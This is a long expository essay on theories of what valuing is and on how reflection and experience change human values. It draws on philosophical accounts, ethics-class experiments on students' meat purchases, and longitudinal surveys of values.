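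Jahn and Beck leave the choice between the two accounts open, suggesting that it depends partly on what we want the concept of valuing for. The layer account may explain behaviour more deeply, whereas the surface account better predicts how a person will act. The surface account also makes excuses harder, because a neglectful partner can't prove that he values someone just by saying so. Jahn and Beck note that, oddly, a person who adopts the surface account because it encourages honest self-examination might examine herself and find that she doesn't value self-examination.

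One can also accept the surface account and still agree with Barak. If a drug ended his depression and all his old reactions came back, one could say that he had kept the dispositions and that the depression had only blocked them. Jahn and Beck's stricter definition of a disposition rules this out. But some allowance for blocking seems necessary, because nobody thinks a woman stops valuing her friends when she falls asleep. If a depressed woman recovers and immediately enjoys her friends' company, without having to grow fond of them again, that is good evidence that she valued them all along.

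### Four cases compared

We can compare the accounts by applying them to the same four people. A hungry man eats a sandwich and has no opinion or feelings about it beyond wanting to eat. An unwilling smoker craves cigarettes, sees nothing good in them and wishes the craving would go away. Another man goes to church every Sunday out of duty. He thinks it is right to go, wants to keep his sense of duty and has a policy of acting on it, but he would feel nothing if the church closed. The fourth person is a mother who loves her child.

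The table shows whether each of them values the sandwich, smoking, churchgoing or the child.

| What valuing is | Hungry man | Unwilling smoker | Churchgoer | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any desire | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A desire one wants to act on (based on Frankfurt) | No | No | Yes | Yes, if she wants her love to guide her |
| A desire to desire (Lewis) | No | No | Yes | Yes, if she wants to go on wanting what is best for the child |
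| A judgement that something is good (Watson's early view) | No | No | Yes | Yes, if she judges the child's welfare good |
| A desire plus a belief that its object is good (Sayre-McCord and Smith) | No | No | Yes | Yes, if she believes the child's welfare good |
| A policy of treating something as a reason (Bratman) | No | No | Yes | Yes, if she has such a policy about the child's needs |
| Scheffler's four conditions | No | No | No | Yes, if she believes the child valuable |
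| Scheffler's conditions without the belief | No, if the emotions have to last | No | No | Yes |
| Caring (Seidman) | No | No | No | Yes |
| A sentiment | No | No, unless she is also fond of smoking | No | Yes |

The accounts disagree mainly about the churchgoer. He has the desires, judgement and policy that the other accounts require, but on the emotional accounts he must also care whether the church stays open. The emotional accounts seem closer to the everyday meaning of valuing something. Yet he gives up every Sunday morning for church, so it would be strange to say that churchgoing has no place among his values. It may be better to say that he values doing his duty, provided that he would at least feel bad about neglecting it.

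Almost any loving parent will meet the extra conditions in the last column. But the accounts based on desire, judgement or policy require some attitude beyond her love, whereas on the caring and sentiment accounts her love is enough. This is an advantage of the latter two, because a parent can value her child without having thought about her own desires or about what is good.

Hunger alone counts as valuing only on the account that treats any desire as valuing. The other accounts differ only in what else the hungry man must have, such as a wish to keep his appetite, a belief that the meal is good, or a lasting love of food.

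Hunger comes closest to valuing if we drop the belief from Scheffler's conditions. A hungry man may be cheered by the smell of cooking and disappointed to find the café shut. He sees nothing inappropriate in these feelings, and he treats the opening hours of the next café as a reason to hurry. But he would happily eat somewhere else, so he just wants to stop being hungry, and he will lose interest in both cafés once he has eaten. By contrast, if Rafael really values football, he will still be talking about the German players when there is no match to watch.

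## How reflection changes what people value

Rafael came to value football without thinking about it. People also seem to gain and lose values by thinking, and the man who stopped praying may have lost one this way. But if he prayed only because he believed that God listened and helped, he lost a belief about what prayer achieves and kept his values.

One way to tell whether a former believer's values have changed is to imagine that new evidence convinced him God exists. If he would start praying again at once, his values were the same all along. If he would say that even a real God doesn't deserve worship, he has stopped valuing worship for its own sake. Only the second case is value change in the sense used here, because the difference would remain even if his beliefs about the facts were what they used to be.

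Questionnaires can't easily detect that difference. The psychologists Bardi and Goodwin define value change as any change, even a temporary one, in how important a value is to a person, as shown by how the person rates or ranks it. The man would probably give religion a lower rating whether he had lost a belief or a value.

### Whether values change at all

Some writers doubt that values change in the strict sense. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat people's tastes as stable over time, like the Rocky Mountains, and much the same from person to person.

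Their main example is music. People who listen to a lot of good music usually come to want more of it, which looks like a change of taste. Stigler and Becker argue that what a listener wants is musical appreciation, which she produces from her time and her skill:

appreciation = f(listening time, skill)

skill now = h(past appreciation, education)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of Bach gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and gives her three units ten years later. Each unit then takes her twenty minutes of listening instead of sixty. She consumes more appreciation for the same reason that shoppers buy more bread when its price falls, and she wants it no more than she did before. Each dose of heroin, by contrast, reduces the euphoria that later doses will give. The same euphoria then requires more heroin, so a user who is determined to have it takes more.

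Stigler and Becker concede that nobody can prove their hypothesis directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. They adopt it because an economist who attributes a change in behaviour to taste stops looking for other causes. That is a good reason for economists to adopt it, but it isn't evidence about what goes on in a listener's mind.

Wentworth and Lorell (2024) argue in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* that people often discover values they already had. When people say they thought they wanted something until they tried it, they sound as if they are correcting a mistake. In this account, a person treats a rewarding feeling as evidence that she values what caused it, much as she treats wet pavement as evidence of rain.

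In one example, a man eats escamoles and enjoys them, so he concludes that they are good. When he learns that they are ant larvae, he feels disgusted and thinks less of them. Then he hears that they are healthy and thinks more of them, because he already believes that he values health. Finally, he reflects on his disgust and recognizes that he is automatically averse to putting insects in his mouth, whatever his values are, so the disgust is weak evidence about his values. His opinion of escamoles partly recovers, though he may still feel queasy.

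This last step is ordinary reasoning about probabilities. Suppose he starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance that eating insects goes against his values, and that if it does, he is certain to feel disgust. If he thinks he would otherwise have only a 10 per cent chance of feeling it, the disgust ought to impress him:

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.81

But if he would feel it 90 per cent of the time anyway, it should hardly change his mind:

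0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.32

This kind of reflection separates a person's values from her drives and reflexes. But Wentworth and Lorell say little about what makes something one of her values before she discovers it, except that it is a structure in her mind and not the same as her choices, statements or pleasure. The way people talk is not strong evidence for Wentworth and Lorell's view, because someone whose values had really changed might also describe the change as a discovery.

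Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, argues that values are malleable. A person can replace, add or refine values, but Ammann counts these as real changes only if the person could have developed differently. If a child was always going to become a pacifist, growing up merely revealed a value she already had. But a child's hatred of violence could lead her either to pacifism or to support for a strong state that keeps violent people in check.

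Ammann argues mainly that people can't have values about things they have no idea of. Nobody is born with a complete picture of the world, so everyone eventually meets something new and has to form an attitude towards it. New methods of contraception, for example, raised questions about sex and marriage that people had not faced before.

However, forming a preference about something new doesn't necessarily mean that a person's values have changed. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), de Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, although the two have never met and the cousin may never have thought about it. Anyone who values being healthy already has a reason to object to the scorpion. Ammann's argument depends on cases like the child's, in which a person's existing values don't determine the answer.

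A defender of fixed values can still say that the change was only superficial. Someone who wants chocolate loses interest in a yellow box when he learns that it is empty, but his values haven't changed. Perhaps a man who comes to love poetry has likewise only found a new way to get pleasure. Ammann replies that a theorist can always invent a deeper value to explain a change, and that saying the man values pleasure doesn't help predict whether he will take to jazz as well. This is a good objection to assuming that a fixed value lies behind every change, but it doesn't rule out such a value, since people might want only pleasure and still be hard to predict.

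Evidence could help decide between these views. If the man reads poetry only for pleasure, he should give it up once he finds something that pleases him more for less effort. Discovery and malleability are harder to tell apart, but one test is to have similar people hear the same arguments in different orders. If they are discovering values they already had, they should agree once they have all heard every argument. If they still disagree because of what they heard first, reflection has partly created their values. Researchers can make two groups similar on average by assigning people at random, but experiments on reflection have mostly tested whether the groups diverge, not whether they converge again once the second group hears the same arguments.

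### What reflection does

The simplest thing reflection can do is correct a belief. De Font-Reaulx imagines Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values not having the flu. (He uses "value" broadly, for anything a person wants or prefers.) The value of an outcome is what it is worth in itself, plus its impact on everything else she cares about:

value of X = intrinsic value of X + sum of X's impacts

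impact = expected value if X happens − expected value if it does not

Correcting a belief can change many of a person's instrumental values without changing any final one. Suppose having the flu is worth −100 to Miriam and not having it is worth 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 4 per cent with the vaccine and 10 per cent without, so the vaccine is worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her. If her doctor tells her she is already immune, both estimates drop to zero, and so does the vaccine's value. She no longer wants the vaccine, but she dislikes the flu as much as ever.

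Reflection can also remove inconsistency. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls described how a person compares her general principles with her judgements about particular cases and revises whichever seems less secure, until they fit together. He called the result reflective equilibrium. Suppose a woman believes people should always keep their promises, and she has promised to lend her car to a friend, who turns up drunk. She is sure she shouldn't hand over the keys, so she revises her principle to allow exceptions.

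Seeking reflective equilibrium can change final values, because a person may resolve a conflict by revising the principle itself. A man who believes that all suffering matters but eats factory-farmed meat could stop eating it, or he could decide that animal suffering matters less than he thought. Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium. If they would not, the process does more than reveal values that people already share.

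Some values are too vague to act on until a person makes them more specific. A man who wants to be a good father has to work out whether that means earning more or being home for supper. If he decides on supper, being home for it becomes part of what he means by being a good father. Ammann would call this refinement, provided the man could reasonably have decided otherwise. He has kept his old value in a sense, but what he values for its own sake is now more definite.

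Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, objected that making judgements consistent doesn't justify them if they had no support to begin with. A person could reach equilibrium with a consistent set of prejudices. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed testing desires against facts instead. The person brings the relevant information to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, without anyone praising or pressuring them. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and he called a desire rational if it would survive it.

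A man who grew up poor may be unable to stop saving long after he has plenty. Whenever he is about to turn down a holiday, he pictures his bank balance and what another thousand pounds would and wouldn't change. Brandt thought that childhood deprivation can exaggerate people's desires, and that exposure to the facts would weaken these desires. Lewis's imaginative acquaintance is similar, but it tests what a person wants to want.

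Vividly picturing facts can also destroy desires that involve no mistake. A woman who pictured her guests' digestion at every dinner party might stop enjoying the parties, although she would have learned nothing that counts against them. Brandt's method can therefore change what people value without showing that the desires they lost were bad.

None of these methods works on thirst. A thirsty woman's desire to drink doesn't depend on a belief that water is good for her, so she has no belief to correct. Noticing that her thirst conflicts with her judgement doesn't weaken it, just as it didn't weaken the examiner's hunger. Deciding on tea makes her wish for a drink more specific but doesn't reduce her thirst.

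Brandt's method relies on repetition as well as judgement, but it can only affect what the woman does about her thirst, because picturing the facts doesn't dilute her blood. Repetition did change how Liu and colleagues' animals responded to a drink, but the animals were actually drinking each time.

### Confronting people with their own rankings

The American psychologist Milton Rokeach began trying to change people's values experimentally in the 1960s. He defined a value as an enduring belief about a way of behaving or an end, as quoted by Hollen, who worked on the same research programme at Michigan State University.

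Rokeach had students rank a list of values by importance. Many put freedom near the top and equality much lower. According to *Attitude Change and Values* (Brown, 1972), Rokeach then told them that this meant they valued freedom for themselves but not for others, and that the gap between the two rankings was widest among opponents of civil rights.

The procedure raised students' rankings of both equality and freedom. In 1971, Rokeach reported that the changes were still detectable more than a year later, and that these students were more likely than others to respond when a civil rights organisation invited them to join. The response matters because joining an organisation takes more effort than ticking a different box.

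Rokeach thought people changed their values because they were dissatisfied with themselves, but his procedure combined several things that could have influenced participants. McLellan tried to separate these in a dissertation by comparing the effects of showing students their own value rankings, showing them their peers' rankings and explaining what the rankings meant. McLellan randomly assigned the students to one of four treatments or a control group and tested them again four weeks later.

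The explanation was also a poor argument, because a student can consistently rank freedom above equality if she thinks everyone's freedom matters more than everyone's equality. Students who changed their rankings may have noticed a real conflict in their values, but they may also have wanted to avoid resembling opponents of civil rights. Rokeach's results show that a short confrontation can have lasting effects, but they don't show that good reasoning produced those effects.

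### How few reasons people have ready

People may be open to such pressure because they have rarely thought about why they hold their values. In *Values as truisms*, Maio and Olson (1998) tested whether values are like the belief that brushing one's teeth is healthy, which almost everyone shares and hardly anyone questions. They found that asking people to analyse their reasons for particular values was enough to change those values.

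In a second experiment, analysing reasons changed people's values only if the researchers had not given them supporting arguments. This fits the explanation that people looked for reasons, found few and adjusted the value accordingly. A third experiment found the effect in people who differed on a range of psychological measures. In *Values with Greg Maio*, an episode of the podcast Opinion Science, Maio points out that people tend to agree on abstract values such as equality but have trouble explaining them.

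This kind of value change may not be an improvement. Someone who values equality less after failing to produce an argument for it has learned about her memory or her debating skill, but perhaps nothing about equality. She might have judged it better if she had first read a good book on the subject.

Reflection can strengthen a value as well as weaken it. In *The vulnerability of values to attack*, Bernard, Maio and Olson (2003) found that people who had first worked out a defence of equality were less persuaded by a message attacking it than people who had not. Maio, Olson and colleagues (2001) also report, in *Addressing discrepancies between values and behavior*, that reasons are motivating, so thinking about why a value matters may lead people to act on it more.

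### Meat purchases after an ethics class

Until recently, there was almost no evidence about whether studying ethics changes what people do outside the classroom. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, found only four relevant data sets, two on honesty in the laboratory and two on donations to student charities. Together they suggested no overall effect.

The best evidence now comes from *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* by Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer (2020). Before the study, Cokelet and Singer expected students to buy less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable difference.

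Researchers divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside, into two groups. One group read an article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. The other group read an article about giving to charity. Each group had one 50-minute discussion and received a link to an optional video. The researchers obtained 13,642 campus food receipts for 495 of the students, who did not know that anyone would look at what they bought.

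In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2021) taught meat ethics to everyone in three courses and showed about half of them an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. They had receipts for 113 of these students and compared them with 226 students who weren't taking the courses. This time they registered their main predictions in advance.

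The table shows the share of purchases that contained meat before and after the class. The last column leaves out most snacks and drinks.

| Group | All purchases | Purchases of $4.99 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2020: meat ethics | 28% → 25% | 52% → 45% |
| 2020: charity | 28% → 29% | 52% → 52% |
| 2021: meat ethics with film | 30% → 21% | 51% → 37% |
| 2021: meat ethics without film | 30% → 25% | 50% → 47% |
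| 2021: not taking the courses | 31% → 30% | 52% → 53% |

Contrary to Schwitzgebel's prediction, students bought noticeably less meat after a single class, and in the first study the reduction lasted at least several weeks. Of the 133 students with enough later receipts to judge, only one had clearly become a vegetarian. Most of the drop came from many students eating a little less meat.

In the first study, students were not assigned strictly at random, and everyone who taught the meat class was a vegetarian. The researchers also gave all the students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and only 10 per cent of those who used one chose a meatless meal, whichever class they had taken. In the follow-up, most of the teachers ate meat, and their students cut back about as much as the vegetarians' students did. But the drop among students who did not see the film was only just statistically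 significant, and was not significant for larger purchases.

The classes also changed opinions. In the first study, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group. In the follow-up, agreement rose from 37 to 54 per cent. But in the first study, students' opinions were only weakly related to what they bought. The correlation was −0.13, so opinions accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in meat purchases.

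This weak link makes it hard to say what changed. Some students may have come to believe that eating meat is wrong, others may already have believed it and decided to act on it, and others may just have found meat less appealing. Even the students who were persuaded may not have changed a final value. Most people already care about both suffering and enjoying their food, and Rachels asks them to compare the two. A student who does so and then orders a meatless meal may have resolved an inconsistency, or learned how farms treat pigs, without caring about anything new.

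The charity class shows that an argument can also have the opposite effect. Singer argues that people should give away money they would otherwise spend on luxuries. Students who had read his article were less inclined than students who had read about meat to say they planned to avoid spending large amounts on luxuries. They may have resented being told what to do, or realised how much they would have to give up.

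### Other studies and how long the effects last

Some effects of teaching fade quickly. In *Willful ignorance and moral behavior*, Epperson and Gerster (2026) studied people who prefer not to know how farms treat animals. These people responded especially strongly when they got the information, but the response disappeared within two weeks. We would expect this if the facts had upset them without changing what they valued.

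Effects can also last for years. *Low-Cost Climate-Change Informational Intervention Reduces Meat Consumption Among Students for 3 Years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, 2023) used records of more than 100,000 meals and found that students who had learned about meat's effect on the climate cut their meat consumption by 5.6 percentage points, with no sign of a reversal over three years. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues had interpreted the first year of an earlier study by the same researchers as showing a drop that largely wore off by the end of the year, but the longer record is better evidence. Even a lasting change in behaviour need not involve a change in values, since a student who already cared about the climate could keep eating less meat just because she still believes what she was taught about it.

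Two newer experiments in Britain also found effects, though both were small and recorded only one meal per person. Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, gave people a café voucher after a video of about 40 minutes. Among the 39 people analysed, 73 per cent of those who had watched a film about the environmental harms of animal farming chose a meal without meat, compared with 29 per cent of those who had watched a film about renewable energy. In a second study, 102 students chose a meal for a formal dinner. About 20 per cent of those who had seen a film about the environmental effects or ethics of animal farming picked the plant-based menu, and nobody in the control group did.

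Across the wider literature, the average effect is small. Green, Smith and Mathur, in *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, combined 41 randomised studies that measured what people ate at least a day after treatment began, and found an average reduction of 0.07 standard deviations. The figure rose to 0.2 when they added studies that narrowly failed to meet their standards, which suggests that weaker methods exaggerate the effect. Jan (2025), in *Evaluation 2 of "Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products"*, criticises their methods for handling missing data and estimating effect sizes, and their exclusion of small studies.

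Even if the average is right, it is a poor measure of what reflection can do. Many of the 41 studies used leaflets, videos or signs about how popular the veggie burger was, and few gave people an argument and an hour to discuss it. The ethics classes come closer, but one class is short compared with the months or years a person may spend losing a religion.

### Whether ethicists behave better

Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust found that professors who specialise in ethics behaved no better, on the whole, than other professors. If reflection changes what people value, the change should show in the conduct of those who reflect for a living. The researchers compared the two groups on giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails, keeping in touch with their mothers, littering and stealing library books. They also looked at which German professors joined the Nazi party in the 1930s.

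Philosophers were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but they reported eating it about as often. Their reflection or training seems to have affected their judgements more than their eating habits. They might value avoiding meat if valuing is a form of judgement, but if it requires caring, it is doubtful that many of them do, unless they at least feel some discomfort when they eat meat.

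These comparisons don't show what the ethicists would have been like without ethics. People may go into the subject because they find it hard to behave well, in which case behaving as well as their colleagues would be an improvement. Schwitzgebel suggests another explanation, that people largely behave like those around them. An ethicist eats with colleagues who haven't changed their habits, while a student in a discussion class may have classmates who are thinking of giving up meat. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias has suggested that whatever changes philosophy was going to bring about in professors may have already happened when they were students.

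### Reasoning as rationalisation

The American psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral reasoning usually comes too late to change anything, because people immediately feel that something is right or wrong and then look for reasons to support that feeling, as a lawyer argues for a client. In some of his interviews, people kept condemning a harmless act that disgusted them after they had run out of reasons. If reflection generally works this way, the man who reasons his way out of religion had probably stopped feeling religious before he began reasoning.

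Maio and Olson's findings partly support Haidt, because people who struggle to give reasons for their values probably did not reason their way to them. But these people's values changed when they looked for reasons, which would not normally happen if reasoning only defended the values they already held, as a lawyer defends a client. So reasoning can change values that people did not reach by reasoning.

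The ethics classes are harder for Haidt to explain. Most students like meat and could easily have found excuses for eating it, yet they bought less. Cokelet concludes in *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* (Daily Nous) that reason can be in control for some people. Some of his collaborators are less sure, according to Scientific American. A student may have cut down because the argument was sound, because the thought of a factory farm made her feel sick, or because the person next to her seemed impressed.

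Haidt's theory is compatible with the last two explanations. He accepts that people influence one another by talking, partly because one person's argument can give another a new feeling about the issue. He is more sceptical that people change their own minds by thinking alone, but a discussion class doesn't test that. In the follow-up, students who had not seen the film changed their opinions as much as those who had, which weakens the explanation based on feeling. However, meat purchases fell more among those who had seen it.

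Someone trying to work out what she values may also rationalise. The man in Wentworth and Lorell's example dismisses his disgust at ant larvae because he knows it is automatic. But he has also just found out that he likes the taste, which gives him a motive for dismissing the disgust. To check whether he is rationalising, he could ask whether he is as ready to discount reactions that suit him, such as his pleasure in the taste, which is also automatic.

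## How experience changes what people value

Parenthood, emigration and war can change people's priorities without giving them any new argument. People can consider an argument before deciding whether to accept it, but they can't try out these experiences first. Philosophers have asked whether anyone can rationally choose such a change in priorities. Psychologists have followed thousands of adults for years to measure how much their values shift.

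### Paul on becoming a parent

In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the American philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues that people can't rationally decide whether to have a child in the way they usually try to, by imagining what it would be like. She applies the argument to many other choices in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). It has five steps:

1. To choose rationally, a person estimates how good and how likely each outcome is, then picks the option with the highest expected value.
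2. For most couples, the value of having a child depends largely on what it would be like for them.
3. Nobody can know what it is like before having a child.
4. A childless couple therefore can't give this outcome a value, even a rough one.
5. So they can't rationally choose, on this basis, either to have a child or to stay childless.

Paul supports the third step with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. She learns what it is like to see red only when she leaves, and until then she can't tell whether it will delight or frighten her. Paul thinks childless people are in the same position. Looking after a niece may teach someone to change nappies, but Paul thinks it is too unlike having a child of one's own to show them how that would feel.

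Rules for choosing under ignorance don't solve the problem, because they still require some idea of how bad the outcomes would be. For example, a cautious diner who doesn't know how well a restaurant cooks can order the dish whose worst version is least bad. She doesn't need to know how likely each version is, but she does need some idea of how bad the worst versions would be.

Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it. Tasting Vegemite does this, but it rarely changes anyone's life. Having a child is usually personally transformative as well, meaning it radically changes what it is like to be the parent, perhaps by replacing her central preferences.

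This second kind of change creates a problem even for someone who can foresee everything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman who loves travel and her work scores her present life at 50 and life with a child at 30. If she has a child, she will come to care less about travel, and by her new standards life with the child will score 80 and her old life 40. Her present values favour staying childless by 20 points, but her later values favour having the child by 40. The rule about expected value doesn't specify which set of values she should use. Paul suggests in a footnote that having a child may itself turn an outcome the parent would have disliked into one she likes.

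The woman could ignore her own feelings and look at how other people's lives turn out. Paul cites evidence, which she calls mixed, that parents with children at home are on average less satisfied with their lives than other people. But if Sally has always thought a child would make her happy, it would be strange for her to stay childless just because of the averages.

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reject the fourth step. They argue that a person can estimate how good or bad an experience would be without knowing what it is like, as most people do with torture. In their example, Mary hears of a fairground closet that offers an extremely rare experience, which all of its thousands of customers greatly valued. She has excellent reason to go in. If half of those who eat durian, a strong-smelling fruit, like it and half feel slightly sick, she can give each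 outcome a 50 per cent probability. She can also learn from other people's choices and from her own partly similar experiences.

They add that Paul's argument would rule out far too much. Accepting a first date carries a small chance of parenthood, so if people couldn't put a value on parenthood, they couldn't rationally accept a date. Sharadin (2015) also defends the ordinary way of deciding, arguing that reasonable expectations about what an outcome would be like are enough.

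These replies refute the claim that nobody can evaluate an unfamiliar experience, but they are less help to the woman whose values will change. The closet's customers presumably still cared about the same things afterwards, but a mother who says her child was worth it is judging partly by values she acquired when she had the child. Her testimony is good evidence of what the woman will think after having a child, but it doesn't settle whether that future opinion should guide the woman's decision now.

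### Callard on learning to value something

Paul's parent changes because of something that happens to her, but the American philosopher Agnes Callard argues in her book *Aspiration* (2018) that people often change their own values gradually and on purpose. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, she rejects the assumption that a person makes one decision to change and the transformation then unfolds by itself.

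Callard's best-known example is a student who takes a music appreciation class. She doesn't yet love classical music and has to work to stay awake, but she has some sense that she is missing something good. If someone asked what she hoped to get out of the class, she couldn't give an answer that satisfied her. She would refuse a shortcut that taught her nothing about music, while a classmate who only wants a good grade would happily take it.

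Callard calls the student's reasons "proleptic", meaning that they anticipate a value she can't yet fully appreciate. According to *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), someone with such a reason knows that her appreciation is defective and feels the need to improve it. More familiar reasons don't explain why the student takes the class and listens to the music. If she listened only for the grade, she could stop after the exam, and if she already loved the music, she wouldn't need the class.

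The student wants to love music because of something she has glimpsed in it, whereas the man wants a passion for opera only because he admires passionate people. Reward learning may explain how repeated listening becomes enjoyable, but Callard's account explains why the student keeps listening before she enjoys it.

*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of the book, objects that Callard's aspirants have no actual desire for their pursuits, only intellectual respect. Most people who come to love music probably do enjoy some of it early on, but that enjoyment doesn't explain why a student who likes only the loud passages thinks she is missing something in the quiet ones. A more serious problem is that she may be wrong. A cult recruit may also feel that his understanding is incomplete and try harder to appreciate the leader's teaching. Proleptic reasons can make such effort intelligible,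 but they don't guarantee that there is anything valuable to find.

Callard's account also makes the choice to become a parent seem less uninformed. People who are thinking of having children imagine parenthood and try to learn about it, so they may begin to acquire a parent's values before the child arrives.

### How psychologists measure values

To find out how common such changes are, psychologists ask large numbers of people the same questions several years apart. Most use Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, quotes his definition of values as "desirable trans-situational goals, varying in importance, that serve as guiding principles". A goal is trans-situational if it matters wherever it is relevant, as honesty does both at home and at work. Schwartz also regards values as beliefs that are linked to emotions. People use these beliefs as standards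 for judging actions and events but, in his view, rarely think about them consciously.

His theory arranges ten types of value in a circle. The table lists them in order around the circle, so the last type is next to the first.

| Type | Goal | Wider group |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | Openness to change |
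| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Between openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
| Security | Safety and stability | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would violate social expectations | Conservation |
| Tradition | Respect for customs | Conservation |
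| Benevolence | The welfare of people in one's own group | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence |

Neighbouring types have compatible goals, so people who care a lot about one tend to care about the other. Types on opposite sides conflict. For example, it is hard to seek power over others while treating everyone's welfare as equally important.

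Schwartz's original questionnaire has 57 items, which people rate from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). A simpler one describes imaginary people, such as a woman who wants others to recognise her achievements, and asks how similar each is to the person answering. Since most people call nearly everything on such lists important, researchers usually subtract a person's overall average:

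relative importance = average rating for one type − average rating for all items

If a woman rates security at 6 and her overall average is 5, security scores +1. A man who also rates it at 6 but averages 6.5 gets −0.5, because he rates his other values higher on average. Subtracting each person's average removes differences in how generously people use the scale, but it also means that one value's score can't rise unless another's falls. If a new father comes to care more about security and no less about anything else, his other scores will still fall.

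These questionnaires cover only broad goals, so they would miss a woman's attachment to a particular friend. They also depend on what people say about themselves, so Rafael, who calls professional sport worthless but follows it closely, would give it a low rating. In *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) reply that people arguably have the best access to their own thoughts and feelings, but suggest checking their answers against reports from acquaintances.

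### Two measures of stability

Whether values seem stable also depends on what researchers measure. They can measure mean-level change, which is the change in a group's average, or rank-order stability, which is how much people keep their rank within the group. Suppose three people rate the importance of security at age 30 and again at 40. The table shows two ways their ratings could change.

| Person | At 30 | At 40, if everyone's rating rises | At 40, if two people swap places |
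|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Ben | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Carla | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Correlation with ratings at 30 | | 1 | −1 |

If everyone's rating rises by a point, the average changes but rank-order stability is perfect. If Anna and Carla swap places, the average stays the same although both have changed a lot. A study that reported only one of these measures could completely miss the change that the other would detect.

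### Following the same adults for years

In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) followed 242 German peace activists and sympathisers for 18 years, from an average age of 28 to 46. They also analysed general population survey answers from 7,833 people from West Germany in the same age group. The average age of those surveyed rose from 21 in 1990 to 45 in 2016.

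The table shows how far each published average moved, in standard deviations of the answers in the first survey. The ranges cover people with and without tertiary education.

| Group of values | Activists, 1999–2017 | General population, 1990–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | +0.38 | +0.56 to +0.63 |
| Self-transcendence | +0.19 | +0.31 |
| Openness to change | 0, after a dip in their thirties | −0.73 |
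| Self-enhancement | −0.15 | −0.48 to −0.73 |

The rise of 0.38 standard deviations was noticeable, but it took 18 years. A rise of that size would move an activist from the middle of the group to above where about 65 per cent of the group started.

The figures for the general population need some caution because only 22 per cent of these people gave answers spanning the whole period. Also, their conservation score came from two questions, about the importance of a happy relationship and of having children, which people may answer differently at 45 just because they now have a family. But the activists' conservation scores rose too, and those were based on ratings of social order, politeness and respect for tradition.

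Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that values keep developing throughout adulthood. They point out that over 40 per cent of the variation in the activists' scores came from differences between one person's answers at different times. But steady personal trends explained only about 3 to 6 per cent of the variation. The rest of the change in each person's answers could be temporary shifts or inconsistent answering.

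*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) puts more emphasis on stability. It studied 1,599 people in the Netherlands, aged 16 to 84 at the start, who answered the same questions seven times between 2008 and 2020. The table gives two correlations between the first and last surveys. One compares each person's ranking of values, and the other compares people's positions relative to one another, averaged over nine values.

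| Generation | Born | Each person's own ranking | Positions relative to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent generation | 1925–1945 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Baby boomers | 1946–1964 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Generation X | 1965–1979 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Millennials | 1980–1992 | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Everyone | | 0.61 | 0.44 |

The millennials, whose average age was about 21 in 2008, changed more on average than the older generations. Their rating of stimulation fell by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale, and security, universalism, self-direction and benevolence became more important to them. Younger generations valued hedonism more than older ones did, but no generation's average score for it changed significantly over the 12 years. A single survey could easily have given the impression that people lose interest in pleasure as they age.

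*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) used the same Dutch survey but reached a different conclusion. It included people who had missed some rounds, for a total of 10,860 participants aged 25 to 70, and covered the 11 years up to 2019. Universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year and hedonism by 0.008, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015. Over 11 years, universalism would rise by 0.23 standard deviations at this rate, and stimulation would fall by 0.17. Benevolence and conformity showed no overall trend because they became more important to younger adults and less important to older ones.

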